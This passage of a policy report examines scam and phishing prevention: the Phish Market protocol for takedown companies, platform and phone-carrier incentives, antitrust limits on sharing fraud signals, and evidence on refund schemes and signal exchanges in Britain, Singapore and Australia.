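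The club would give companies new reasons to cheat. One could copy a site from the shared list and claim to have found it independently, though the organisers could catch this by planting fake addresses that appear nowhere else. Readers of the blog pointed out that a company might also create phishing sites to "discover" them, or submit thousands of untested addresses in the hope that some would count. A reader from the takedown company PhishLabs said that such companies often get their raw data from internet providers under contracts that forbid them to pass it on, so some could not share everything even if they wanted to.

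### The Phish Market protocol

The club also needs an organiser that sees every company's list of sites and clients. Takedown companies keep their client lists secret, partly because a competitor could use them to poach customers. Moore and Tal Moran, a cryptographer at Harvard, designed a way to run the same trade without an organiser. Their paper, *The Phish Market Protocol*, calls the company offering an address the seller and the company that may want it the buyer. Each company takes both roles in turn.

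The method relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The buyer can put a number in an envelope that the seller cannot see into, and cannot change the number afterwards. A trade has five steps:

1. The buyer commits to the list of phishing addresses it already knows.
2. The seller sends a tag, usually the name of the bank that the site imitates, along with a sealed copy of the address.
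3. The buyer chooses either to open the address or to receive a secret key. It cannot have both, and the seller cannot tell which it chose.
4. The buyer sends a sealed payment, which contains a 1 if it is real and a 0 if it is counterfeit.
5. The buyer supplies two proofs, one that the payment is real and one that it already knew the address.

The two proofs in step 5 cannot both be true, because a buyer that already knew the address owes nothing. The buyer therefore has to fake at least one, which requires a secret key. It starts with one key, which can fake either proof but not both. The key offered in step 3 lets it fake the other.

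| Buyer's position | Choice in step 3 | Proof of payment | Proof of prior knowledge | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank is not its client | The key | Faked | Faked | Counterfeit |
| The bank is its client and it knew the site | The address | Faked | Genuine | Counterfeit |
| The bank is its client and the site is new | The address | Genuine | Faked | Real |

A buyer that opens a new address gives up the extra key. It has to use its one remaining key to fake the proof of prior knowledge, so it cannot fake the proof of payment and has to pay. The seller sees two valid-looking proofs and a sealed payment in all three cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

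The seller can add up the sealed payments without opening them. At the end of an agreed period, the buyer opens only the total. Suppose the seller has offered 1,000 addresses, of which 120 imitated the buyer's clients and 50 of those were already on the buyer's list. The total is 70, so the seller learns how many addresses it has sold, but not which ones or which banks they imitated. The companies then settle the bill in the ordinary way.

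Moran and Moore tested the protocol on lists of 8,582 and 17,721 addresses that two large takedown companies compiled in the first two weeks of April 2009. Passing an address from seller to buyer took 5.13 seconds on average and never more than 37. About half of the average delay was time spent waiting behind other addresses on a single modest server. Getting a site removed took hours, so the delay hardly mattered.

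The protocol does not prevent all cheating. A seller could send random text instead of addresses, and the buyer would have to pay because the text would not be on its list. The buyer could then only offer a lower price next time or stop dealing with that seller. A seller could also find out whether a particular bank is the buyer's client by using that bank's tag for every address in a period and checking whether the total is above zero. The buyer can see all the tags and would probably notice, but the seller may already have its answer by then. If a buyer opens an address and then breaks off before paying, the seller has to sue, as it would any other customer who refuses to pay.

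### What the industry did instead

No takedown company appears to have adopted the protocol. Moran and Moore's 2010 conference presentation, *The Phish-Market Protocol*, left open whether any company or bank would use it. Moore had also tried and failed to persuade takedown companies to share data in the ordinary way, according to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*.

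A paid exchange may have failed for the same reason as a free one. It required every company to believe that its own list was incomplete, but Moran and Moore noted that many thought theirs was the best. The company with the most data to sell would have earned fees, but it would also have helped weaker competitors offer its clients nearly as good a service for less. The fees would have had to cover any business it lost this way, which was hard to estimate in advance.

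Companies did share data freely when one gang became a serious enough threat. Computerwoche's *Report blames 'Avalanche' group for most phishing* describes how security companies and the businesses whose customers were being targeted met in Seattle and began to exchange data they had previously kept private. Members who spotted a new Avalanche domain went straight to the registrars, the companies that sell domain names, and several members would press the same registrar at once. Gary Warner, a researcher who took part, said they got fake sites removed much faster than before. Avalanche was unusual because it attacked many brands together, so each company gained directly from every domain that anyone reported, which made the effort worthwhile without a fee.

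Some takedown companies now share part of what they find for free. PhishFort sends the phishing domains it has verified to Spamhaus, whose blocklists many internet and email providers use, and says this protects people well beyond its own clients. Sharing is good publicity, and PhishFort loses less than it would by giving a competitor its full list, because blocking a site is a different service from getting it removed.

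The big platforms have even less to lose by sharing. Google sells businesses access to its lists of unsafe addresses, but it and Meta make most of their money from advertising, so they depend far less than takedown companies on keeping addresses secret. This probably explains why Google could give the Global Signal Exchange more than 100,000 addresses at the start, when takedown companies had refused to exchange theirs. Members can still free ride on such exchanges, as the Aspen Institute's interviewees complained. But a member that only takes signals does less harm than a takedown company that copies a competitor's list, because most contributors are not selling the same thing.

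### Sites that nobody is paid to remove

Fraudulent sites stayed up because of weak incentives as well as a lack of information. Fraudsters used fake job adverts to recruit money mules, which harmed every bank, but the adverts rarely copied any bank's name. *Tackling “phishing”* (2007), a presentation from the same Cambridge group, reported that mule recruitment sites stayed online for 180 hours or more, compared with 10 to 150 hours for phishing sites. Removing a site cost $400 or more, and no bank had a strong reason to pay.

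Suppose, using invented figures, that a recruitment site would cost 20 banks $200 each, or $4,000 in total. Removing it for $400 would save the banks $3,600 as a group, but a bank that paid alone would spend $400 to save $200. A shared fund of $20 per bank would solve the problem, as long as banks didn't leave the others to pay.

Nine years later little had changed. Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, in *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, interviewed 24 people from 18 organisations, who had removed about 1.3 million sites between them. Businesses that fraudsters impersonated usually removed only sites that copied their own brand, even when a site recruiting money mules would have been a better target. Volunteer groups such as Artists Against 419 went after fake companies that copied no real business. Police removed only 0.23% of the sites, though the interviewees counted removals in different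 ways.

Interviewees also complained that some of the companies hosting the sites had little economic reason to act. A host that removes a site quickly spends staff time, risks offending a customer whose site a criminal has hacked, and mostly protects people who are not its customers. One takedown company had seen offenders move to hosts that responded slowly, so a host that does nothing may gain customers. However, two interviewees from service providers thought that removing criminal sites discouraged offenders from coming back, which saves work later.

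### Platforms that sell the adverts

Hosts lose nothing by tolerating abuse, and platforms can profit from it. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected, in internal documents from late 2024, that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to suspicious advertisers below that threshold.

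Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate adverts. It did not give Reuters a corrected figure. It also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months. It has argued elsewhere that scams hurt its business because people who lose money stop trusting what they see.

Meta's argument is plausible over the long run, since a platform full of scams would eventually lose users and honest advertisers. But the platform gets the income immediately and loses trust only slowly, and users who blame the fraudster or their bank may never blame the platform. Even if the true share were 2%, it would come to more than $3 billion a year, which would pay for a lot of checking.

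The 95% threshold gives a rough estimate of how the company weighed wrongful bans against missed fraudsters. A platform trying to minimise harm should ban an advertiser once the expected harm from leaving it alone exceeds the expected harm from banning it wrongly. At 95%, the two are equal only if one wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as one missed fraudster. The higher price for suspicious adverts makes the real ratio somewhat lower, because fewer of them run, but the platform also earns more from each one that does.

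A platform could ban advertisers only in the clearest cases and ask for identity documents at a much lower level of certainty, since an advertiser it wrongly suspects can usually prove its identity and carry on. A company that cared equally about blocking honest advertisers and letting scammers through would probably do this, but one that also counts the lost income has a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

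### Phone companies that carry the calls

Phone companies face a similar conflict. In its May 2026 proposals, the FCC wrote that the wish to increase revenue deters some companies from making even the most basic checks on those that send them calls. It quoted Numeracle, which verifies callers' identities, as arguing that nobody should trust originating providers to do the checking because they earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle has an interest in this conclusion because it sells an alternative, but it is right about how the providers earn money.

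The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a company that originated scam robocalls. Tracebacks repeatedly led to SK Teleco, and through each one the companies next along the route also learned where the calls had come from. Those companies kept carrying its calls. They already had a fraud signal, so sharing more data with them would have achieved little.

Suppose a supplier of scam calls pays a phone company a tenth of a cent per call to carry 20 million calls a month, or $20,000. Nearly all the harm falls on people who are not the company's customers. If the company refuses the calls, it loses that revenue, and the same people still receive the calls through another company unless every company refuses them.

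As with call signatures, protection depends on every company joining, but a common deadline would not be enough here. Once all the others have refused the supplier, the last company can raise its price, so the temptation to break ranks is greatest when cooperation is nearly complete. Only a penalty can offset that temptation. If the phone company earns $20,000 a month from the supplier and a regulator catches it in one month out of ten, the fine has to exceed $200,000 to make refusal the better choice. If the regulator takes two years to remove the company from the network, the average time the FCC took with 31 unresponsive companies, the company will have earned $480,000.

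These incentives are weaker for the large mobile companies that deliver calls. Their own subscribers receive the scam calls and may complain or leave, so these companies have a reason to block or label the calls on arrival, though they would prefer that the calls never reached their networks. A large company could refuse traffic from a provider that sends it scam calls, but the calls might still arrive through an intermediate provider that accepts them. Refusing together would work much better, but it would require competitors to agree on whom to cut off.

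## Does competition law prevent cooperation?

Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) restricts agreements between rivals about whom to do business with, such as an agreement among phone companies to refuse calls from the same supplier. Companies often cite it as a reason for sharing so little information about fraud, but it is a smaller obstacle to sharing than they suggest. It is a serious obstacle to collective blocking, which could do much more to stop suppliers of scam calls.

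### What the law forbids

The main rules are similar in the United States, the EU, Britain and Australia. Competing companies may not agree on what to charge, how much to supply or which customers each will serve. They also risk breaking the law if they jointly refuse to deal with someone, which is called a boycott. A company may usually turn a customer away on its own, but when competitors agree to do so, the customer can no longer go to one of them instead.

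Sharing information is not illegal in itself, but it can let companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. If two banks told each other their planned overdraft fees, each could raise its own with less fear of losing customers. US courts usually apply the "rule of reason", which compares competition under the arrangement with competition without it. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Statement of Interest States Information Sharing Among Competitors Warrants Closer Scrutiny* (2024), the Justice Department considers how commercially sensitive, detailed, widely available and recent the information is.

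A useful fraud signal looks suspicious on three of those four points because it identifies a specific account or website, isn't public, and may be only minutes old. Whether competition law allows companies to share it therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is commercially sensitive.

| Act | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a scam web address | Very low | It reveals nothing about prices, output or honest customers |
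| Sharing a suspect customer's identity | Low to moderate | It shows who deals with whom, and rivals may start turning away the same people |
| Agreeing to cut off a carrier or advertiser | High | It is a joint refusal to deal, and the target may be a competitor |

### Naming a suspect

If Harbour Bank gives Quay Bank a suspect's name, Quay also learns who banks at Harbour. Enough names would amount to a customer list.

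The closest US precedents concern money transfer companies, which use local shops as agents. A shop that one company drops for breaking money-laundering rules can apply to another. Barnett (2008), then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a firm planning a shared database of dropped agents that the department had no present intention to challenge it. Entries would give the agent's name and owners, the date, the company that reported it, and a general reason such as non-payment. The operator would notify each listed agent and supply its record on request. Barnett thought this notice would help keep the entries accurate, which counted in the database's favour under competition law. Privacy advocates also want people to be notified in this way.

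FTC staff reached a similar conclusion in 2013 about a database planned by a trade association of six money transfer companies, and counted keeping out fraudulent agents as a benefit to consumers. But both opinions concern business partners, and the industry had about 600 licensed companies in 2008. An exchange among a few large banks would deserve closer scrutiny, because a small group can coordinate more easily.

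In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice considered a closer parallel, a register through which Spanish lenders shared borrowers' payment records. It ruled that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the register does not identify the lenders, and every lender has access on non-discriminatory terms. The American database of 2008 would have had difficulty meeting the second condition, because its entries named the company that reported each agent.

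### Cutting someone off together

Suppose tracebacks repeatedly lead three large phone companies to the same supplier of scam calls. If each company decides on its own to drop the supplier, it takes little legal risk, even if all three act in the same week. If they meet and agree that none of them will carry its calls, they have organised a boycott. This is riskier because the supplier may compete with them for business customers and can hardly operate if the large networks refuse its traffic.

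Good motives may not protect phone companies that agree to drop a supplier. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers who refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, although the guild argued that the copying was itself wrongful. Courts are now more lenient, and condemn a boycott almost automatically mainly when its members control something the target needs in order to compete. The phone network fits that description fairly well. In 1978 the Court also refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds. Phone companies would therefore be wise to argue that dropping the supplier improves the service they sell, and not just that it prevents harm.

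A government order avoids the problem because the companies don't need to agree on anything. If the FCC removes the supplier from its Robocall Mitigation Database, the phone companies have to stop taking calls directly from it, but such removals have been slow. For advertisers, official lists rarely go beyond unlicensed financial firms. Google and Meta can exchange evidence about an advertiser, but they should decide separately whether to ban it.

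### Protections in the United States

The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* lists malicious web addresses and senders' email addresses among the technical data that companies can share with little antitrust risk. The agencies add that each case depends on its facts and that they could still act against an exchange used as cover for price-fixing. The statement does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

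In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors as outdated. The cybersecurity statement relied on those guidelines, but a footnote to *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* expressly keeps it. The agencies asked the public in February 2026 what new guidance should cover, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Until they finish, companies have to work from statutes, court rulings and enforcement actions.

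The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange technical signs of a cyber threat for security purposes. Under a later section, the act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of prices or customer lists. The act would therefore protect companies that share the address of a password-stealing page, but not companies that agree to cut off its host.

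Congress has let the exemption lapse twice. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* covers the first lapse, and Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) covers the second. The latest extension is a stopgap, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

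| Period | Status of the exemption |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Temporarily extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Renewed |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by the stopgap |

The February renewal was retroactive to the first expiry, according to the law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so companies that had kept sharing information were covered, though they could not have known that at the time. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Unless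 Congress acts, the exemption ends on 11 December 2026.

Even when in force, it covers fraud only where fraud overlaps with hacking. The definition of a threat indicator in the U.S. Code (2020) includes ways of tricking a legitimate user into unwittingly defeating a security control. A fake bank login page fits this definition because the victim gives away a password. An authorised payment scam doesn't defeat a security control, so the fraudster's phone number or mule account probably falls outside the definition. The New Hampshire robocall didn't attack a computer system. The 2014 statement has much the same limit.

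Banks have a partial substitute in Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, whose protection from lawsuits presumably extends to private antitrust claims.

A wider exemption looks unlikely. AI developers have sought one to coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption for AI safety but welcomed guidance, including prompt replies to companies that ask about a specific plan. Such guidance would also suit anti-fraud groups.

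### Permission in Australia, Britain and the EU

Australian companies can ask the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) in advance to authorise conduct that might otherwise break competition law. Authorisation protects them from court action. In July 2023 the Australian Banking Association, which had 20 member banks, applied for authorisation to develop joint anti-scam measures. The ACCC (2023) granted interim authorisation, with conditions, in less than four weeks.

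In October the ACCC proposed to authorise the work. It expected the work to prevent losses before a mandatory code arrived, but worried that the banks might also cooperate in ways that limited customers' redress, so it proposed reporting conditions. The concern is sensible, because banks that meet to discuss scams could easily end up agreeing to limit refunds to victims. According to the ACCC's *Draft Determination* (2023), the association had asked for only 12 months, so the authorisation it sought would have expired long before December 2026. The duties in the Scams Prevention Framework will reduce the need for another authorisation.

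In Britain and the EU, companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority each published guidelines on agreements between competitors in 2023. Both cover all industries and treat current prices and future plans as the most sensitive information, which suggests that sharing scam web addresses would raise little difficulty. The EU's Payment Services Regulation will make some sharing compulsory for banks. Once it applies, it will settle part of the question for them, because EU competition law does not punish companies for conduct that legislation leaves them no choice about.

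### Does fear of antitrust stop sharing?

The US agencies issued their 2014 statement because lawyers had been advising some companies that sharing information might raise antitrust concerns. Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* reports that before the 2015 act, companies' chief lawyers were reluctant to share because they feared lawsuits and regulators. Those fears also covered claims over leaked personal data, so it is hard to tell how much they concerned competition law. Trade groups lobbying for renewal ask for all the protections together, so their requests don't help separate these concerns.

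The agencies' published replies give companies little reason for alarm. Besides the money transfer databases, the Justice Department cleared an electricity research group's plan to share cyber threats in 2000 and a threat exchange called TruSTAR in 2014, as Venable (2014) reports. These replies are a favourable sample, since a group that expected a refusal probably wouldn't ask. But money transfer companies went on to build a database of agents they had dropped, which Western Union's *Money Transmitter Alliance (MTA) Unveils Tool to Strengthen Compliance* describes. FIRE and the Global Signal Exchange have also grown without a specific exemption for fraud. It probably helps that much of their sharing is between different kinds of company, such as banks and social platforms, which compete very little.

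Commercial rivalry can also stop companies from sharing information, just as it kept the takedown companies from swapping phishing lists, but antitrust is a more respectable reason to give in public.

A lawsuit can still close a cooperative scheme before any court rules on it. In August 2024 the social platform X sued the World Federation of Advertisers, accusing its brand safety group of organising an advertising boycott. The federation shut the group down within days, citing the drain on resources. The case was not about fraud, but it suggests that a small non-profit exchange has good reason to avoid anything that looks like a joint refusal to deal.

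### When cooperation shuts out small rivals

Cooperation can also favour large companies at the expense of small ones. When the Australian banks applied for authorisation, the Consumer Action Law Centre, Choice and Financial Rights Legal Centre (2023) warned the regulator that granting it might give the association's members a significant advantage over other banks. They proposed requiring the association to tell the body representing customer-owned banks about major findings that affected banks' ability to stop scams. Excluding small banks would also weaken fraud prevention, because mules would move to the banks that did not receive the warnings. The US act of 2015 does not help excluded companies, because it gives nobody a right to receive what others share.

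Companies can also use blocking to harm competitors. In 2016, the security company Malwarebytes began flagging programs from a rival, Enigma Software, as potentially unwanted. Enigma sued, and in 2019 a US appeals court ruled that Section 230, which protects companies that block objectionable material, does not cover blocking for anticompetitive reasons.

A powerful founder can shape an exchange without excluding anybody. Google helped to found the Global Signal Exchange, and Meta decides what its FIRE partners receive. Even a rule that looks neutral can favour large or small companies. Suppose an exchange flags any phone company with scams in more than 1% of its calls. A small company that carries 50,000 calls a day, including 1,000 scam calls from one bad customer, has a rate of 2% and is flagged. A large company with 250,000 scam calls among 50 million has a rate of 0.5% and is not flagged,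 although it carries 250 times as many scam calls. A limit on the number of scam calls would favour small companies instead, so both the rate and the number should be public.

Open membership addresses the concern about excluding competitors, but it could also let fraudsters join and check whether anyone has noticed their sites. According to Orrick's *FTC Advisory Opinion Supports Money Transmitters' Proposed Information Exchange* (2013), the planners of the 2013 money transfer database avoided this by admitting any licensed non-bank company. Licensing works as an entry test only if the licensor checks applicants properly. The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database would be a poor test because the FCC does not properly check companies before listing them.

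An exchange should promptly tell a company that it has been listed and let it appeal to someone who doesn't compete with it. A dishonest carrier might respond to the notice by setting up a new company, but without notice an honest one could lose most of its business before it learns why calls are failing. An outside operator makes appeals more credible and can hide from members which of them supplied a flag. FTC staff counted the use of an outside vendor in favour of the 2013 database. TruSTAR's operator made members promise not to share competitively sensitive information.

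The best protection against a boycott claim is to let each member decide what to do about a flag, as the Global Signal Exchange does. But a phone company that earns money from scam calls can then ignore the flag, and its competitors cannot safely agree to stop it without an order from a regulator.

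## Have shared signals and liability reduced losses?

The evidence is better for refund rules than for signal exchanges. An independent evaluation found that the losses covered by Britain's refund scheme fell by about a fifth after the scheme began, but could not establish how much of the fall the scheme caused. The few figures for money saved by signal exchanges come from the organisations that run or sell them.

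A good study would compare companies that adopted a measure with similar companies that had not, because fraud also rises and falls with payment volumes, new technology and the habits of criminals. It would measure how much money people lost and check whether fraud had moved to another bank, payment method or country. None of the results below fully meets these conditions, but some come much closer than others.

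### National losses

National totals count actual losses, including most of those displaced within the country, but they have no comparison group, so they are weak evidence for the effect of any particular measure.

| Country | Losses in 2025 | Change on 2024 | Losses in the first half of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$2.18 billion | +7.8% | | |
| Singapore | S$913.1 million | −17.9% | S$410.6 million | −17.9% |
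| United Kingdom | £1.28 billion | +4% | £659.5 million | +8% |

Reported scam losses in Australia peaked at A$3.1 billion in 2022 and fell to A$2.03 billion in 2024, with a drop of more than 25% in the final year. The National Anti-Scam Centre opened in 2023, but several large banks also began to delay or limit payments to cryptocurrency exchanges that year, so the decline cannot be credited to the Centre alone. No compulsory duties had started during this period, so they cannot explain any of the decline.

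Losses then rose in 2025, although the National Anti-Scam Centre had over 7,500 scam web addresses removed, at least 30% more than in 2024, and referred more than four times as many phone numbers and sender names to phone companies. Reports of text-message scams fell from 77,365 to 29,058, while reports of online scams that cost the victim money rose by 31.8%. Scammers seem to have moved from texts to online channels, but many people who report a scam text have lost nothing, so the two counts do not measure the same thing.

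Singapore has the most encouraging trend of the three. Losses fell in 2025 for the first time in years, and cases fell by 27.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) then reported a fall in losses from S$500.2 million to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026. The identical percentages in the table are a coincidence.

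The latest fall in losses may shrink, because the police revise their figures upwards. They first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). Their first figure for the same period of 2024 was S$385.6 million, which they raised to S$522.4 million after reclassifying cases. The first published figure for 2026 is 10% lower than the first published figure for 2025. If the police raised the 2026 figure by as much as the 2024 one, it would show a rise in losses instead.

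Singapore's rule on sharing losses between banks and phone companies probably had little to do with the improvement, since it excludes payments that victims make themselves, which made up 80.8% of cases in the first half of 2026. Other measures are more likely causes. The government issued directives against impersonation to Apple, Google and Meta, restricted suspects' access to services such as bank accounts and phone lines, and capped the number of SIM cards one person could hold on monthly contracts. Courts have also begun to sentence scammers to caning. New codes of practice for platforms came in August 2026, too late to affect these figures.

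More than half of the fall came from cryptocurrency, where losses dropped from S$114.9 million to S$65.5 million. The police think their new tracing team and public warnings may have helped. But losses to fraudsters who pose as suppliers or executives by email nearly tripled, to S$57.3 million. The totals depend on a small number of large cases. About 790 cases, or 4.7%, involved at least S$100,000, while more than half involved less than S$2,000.

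The United Kingdom made the clearest change in liability when its refund scheme began in October 2024, but its fraud totals have risen since. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) recorded 4.06 million cases in 2025. Bank impersonation, false invoices and fake requests from company bosses fell to record lows, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. According to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), losses to authorised payment scams were 22% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while losses to unauthorised fraud, such as card theft, fell by 2%.

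UK Finance concludes that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". It represents the banks that pay the refunds, so it has a reason to take this view. It also dates each scam in its figures by when the bank closes the claim, which can be long after the victim paid.

### The evaluation of Britain's refund scheme

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which created the scheme, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to write the *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The evaluation is the most careful published test of a liability rule among the countries covered here. Frontier collected monthly data from 23 banks and other payment firms, which together handle 95% of payments over Faster Payments.

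The consultants compared April to December 2023 with the scheme's first year, from October 2024 to September 2025, and left out the months between, when firms were preparing. They dated each scam by the day the victim paid. Recent victims had had less time to notice and complain, so the consultants counted only scams that victims reported within six months. They also adjusted for a yearly summer peak.

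Losses were about 21% lower in the scheme's first year, equivalent to £73 million a year. They also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that customers sent, so customers sending less money does not explain the drop. If scams that victims report later show the same percentage fall, the saving would be £91 million.

Before the scheme, firms had generally paid nothing for scam money that arrived in their accounts. The scheme started for every firm at once, leaving no unaffected firms for comparison, so Frontier Economics looked at whether firms with more to lose had improved more. Among the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, that rate fell by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, it fell by no more than 23%, and at some it did not fall at all.

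The scheme also gave firms outside an earlier voluntary refund code a new reason to stop their customers from paying fraudsters. In 2023 these firms refunded 17% of losses, while the code's members refunded 68%. One firm outside the code told the consultants that the scheme was "the main driver behind the investment" in new controls, and that its losses were about 50% below forecast.

This pattern is good evidence that the scheme had some effect, but it probably exaggerates the size. Firms with an unusually bad 2023 would tend to improve anyway, and weaker firms were adopting controls that others already had. Britain also made other changes at about the same time. Frontier Economics lists a wider rollout of the check that a payee's name matches the account, which reached about 99% of Faster Payments, and a law, in effect since 30 October 2024, that lets banks hold suspicious payments for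 longer. The name check had covered about 90% of payments for years, so its last expansion was probably a minor cause.

The PSR nevertheless announced that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy". The consultants, more cautiously, called the scheme a key driver and at least partly responsible for the fall, but could not be definitive about the size of its effect. They also thought that fraud would have grown without the scheme, in which case its true effect could be larger than the measured fall.

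Some scams may have shifted to payments abroad, which the scheme excludes. Losses on these payments from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the scheme, and most of it is already counted in the figures that show an overall fall.

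The consultants set the £73 million against the firms' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention, claims handling and paperwork, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracting all £39 million of the growth in payments abroad changes the result to between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Attributing all of that growth to the scheme is harsh, but the result depends heavily on how much fraud the scheme displaced to payments abroad.

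The evaluation found little sign that refunds had made people careless or tempted them to invent claims. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5% because the customer was lying, though some firms suspect more lying than they can prove. This finding could change if awareness of the scheme grows, since only 24% of consumers knew about it in January 2025 and so most had no refund in mind when they paid.

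The share of victims' losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. PSR (2026) reports a higher figure, 88% over the first 18 months, but that excludes claims firms judged ineligible. Refund rates ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another. This is partly because firms record claims differently, but one firm also used the carelessness exception in over a quarter of cases while others never used it.

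The rise in 2026 is harder to reconcile with the evaluation than the rise in 2025. Frontier Economics attributes the 2025 difference to timing. Investment scams can take 18 months on average to surface, according to a firm that helps victims claim, and many of the claims closed in 2025 therefore concerned older scams. When Frontier Economics left out investment scams and counted by claim date, its figures matched UK Finance's.

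That explanation fits the first half of 2026 less well. The number of authorised payment scams rose by 25% to 138,345, and about 69% of these were purchase scams, which victims usually notice when the goods fail to arrive. Losses were roughly £57 million higher than a year earlier, which is large compared with an estimated saving of £73 million over a whole year. Some of the increase may have come from payments outside the scheme, because UK Finance also counts losses from larger companies and transfers abroad. However, PSR data show that firms closed about 58,400 refundable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. The scheme may have lowered losses once without stopping their growth.

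The scheme strengthened controls within firms more than sharing between them. Most firms improved their own monitoring or bought outside tools. Some also reported working together more, but real-time sharing remained difficult, and smaller firms doubted it would be worth the cost. Attempts to make data sharing compulsory had stalled.

### What signal exchanges and joint teams have reported

The largest claimed benefit from shared signals is for Scam Signal, a tool that lets a bank ask a phone company whether a customer is on a call. FICO, which sells it as part of its fraud software, reports that UK banks using it had 41% fewer scam victims, 44% lower fraud losses and 55% fewer false positives. These banks also used FICO's system for messaging customers during a payment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the phone companies' data and how much from the messages.

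The 41% probably covers a narrower group than all scam victims, since only 16% of authorised payment scams began by phone or text in the first half of 2026. Barclays forecast a 6% reduction in card fraud when it adopted the tool, according to FICO (2025). Card fraud and authorised payment scams are different, so the two figures do not conflict, but neither is a good guide to what another bank would gain.

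UK Finance ran a more informative test with a large platform to see whether shared intelligence improved the screening of adverts. The platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts, which at least implies a comparison with screening that lacked the extra data. If it had been catching 50 of every 100 fraudulent adverts, it would now catch 65. The result does not include how many honest adverts the platform stopped or whether the fraudulent advertisers came back with new ones.

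Other savings figures are small or rest on assumptions. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025 and credited them with saving £4.9 million, or about £5 a record. Stop Scams UK's *What your membership delivered in 2025-26* reports that a programme using phone company data and a chatbot found over 1,500 suspected mule accounts before the banks did, with an estimated saving of more than £5 million. Stop Scams UK also runs 159, a phone number that connects callers to their bank. It calculates that the line would have saved £4.5 million if 1% of calls each prevented a £1,000 loss. The 1% is an assumption, and at 0.1% the saving would be £450,000.

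Other results are only counts of activity. Stop Scams UK's members passed 26,000 mule-account signals to technology platforms. Google used data from Britain's National Crime Agency against some 50,000 accounts, and the phone company VodafoneThree blocked two million texts. Stop Scams UK reports that its work led to the removal of just over 6,000 fraudulent accounts, profiles and phone numbers. Even if all of them came from the 26,000 signals, fewer than one signal in four led to a removal. One of its better measures is the hit rate for phone numbers it took from scam texts and sent to WhatsApp, about half of which turned out to be linked to fraudulent activity there.

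The effect of Australia's joint teams on losses is also unclear. The third team, which worked on romance scams, reported in March 2026. The National Anti-Scam Centre said the team's work highlighted the value of coordinated action, but did not estimate the losses it prevented. Australians lost A$139.9 million to romance scams in 2025, so even a modest effect would be worth having and measuring.

Singapore has tried a shared list, the National Scams List, with its banks. The police say it helped participating banks find scam accounts that nobody had reported, but they gave no number.

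| Result | Compared with | Measures losses | Looks for displacement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British refunds (Frontier Economics) | Earlier months, and firms with less to lose | Yes | Yes, partly | Moderate |
| Singapore's national trend | Earlier years | Yes | Inside the country | Weak for any one measure |
| Australia's national trend | Earlier years | Yes | Inside the country | Weak for any one measure |
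| Scam Signal (FICO) | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Weak |
| Advert screening (UK Finance) | Apparently, screening without shared data | No, adverts detected | Unclear | Moderate for detection only |
| Mule accounts found early (Stop Scams UK) | The banks' own detection | By estimate | No | Weak |

### Why counts of blocked items say little about harm

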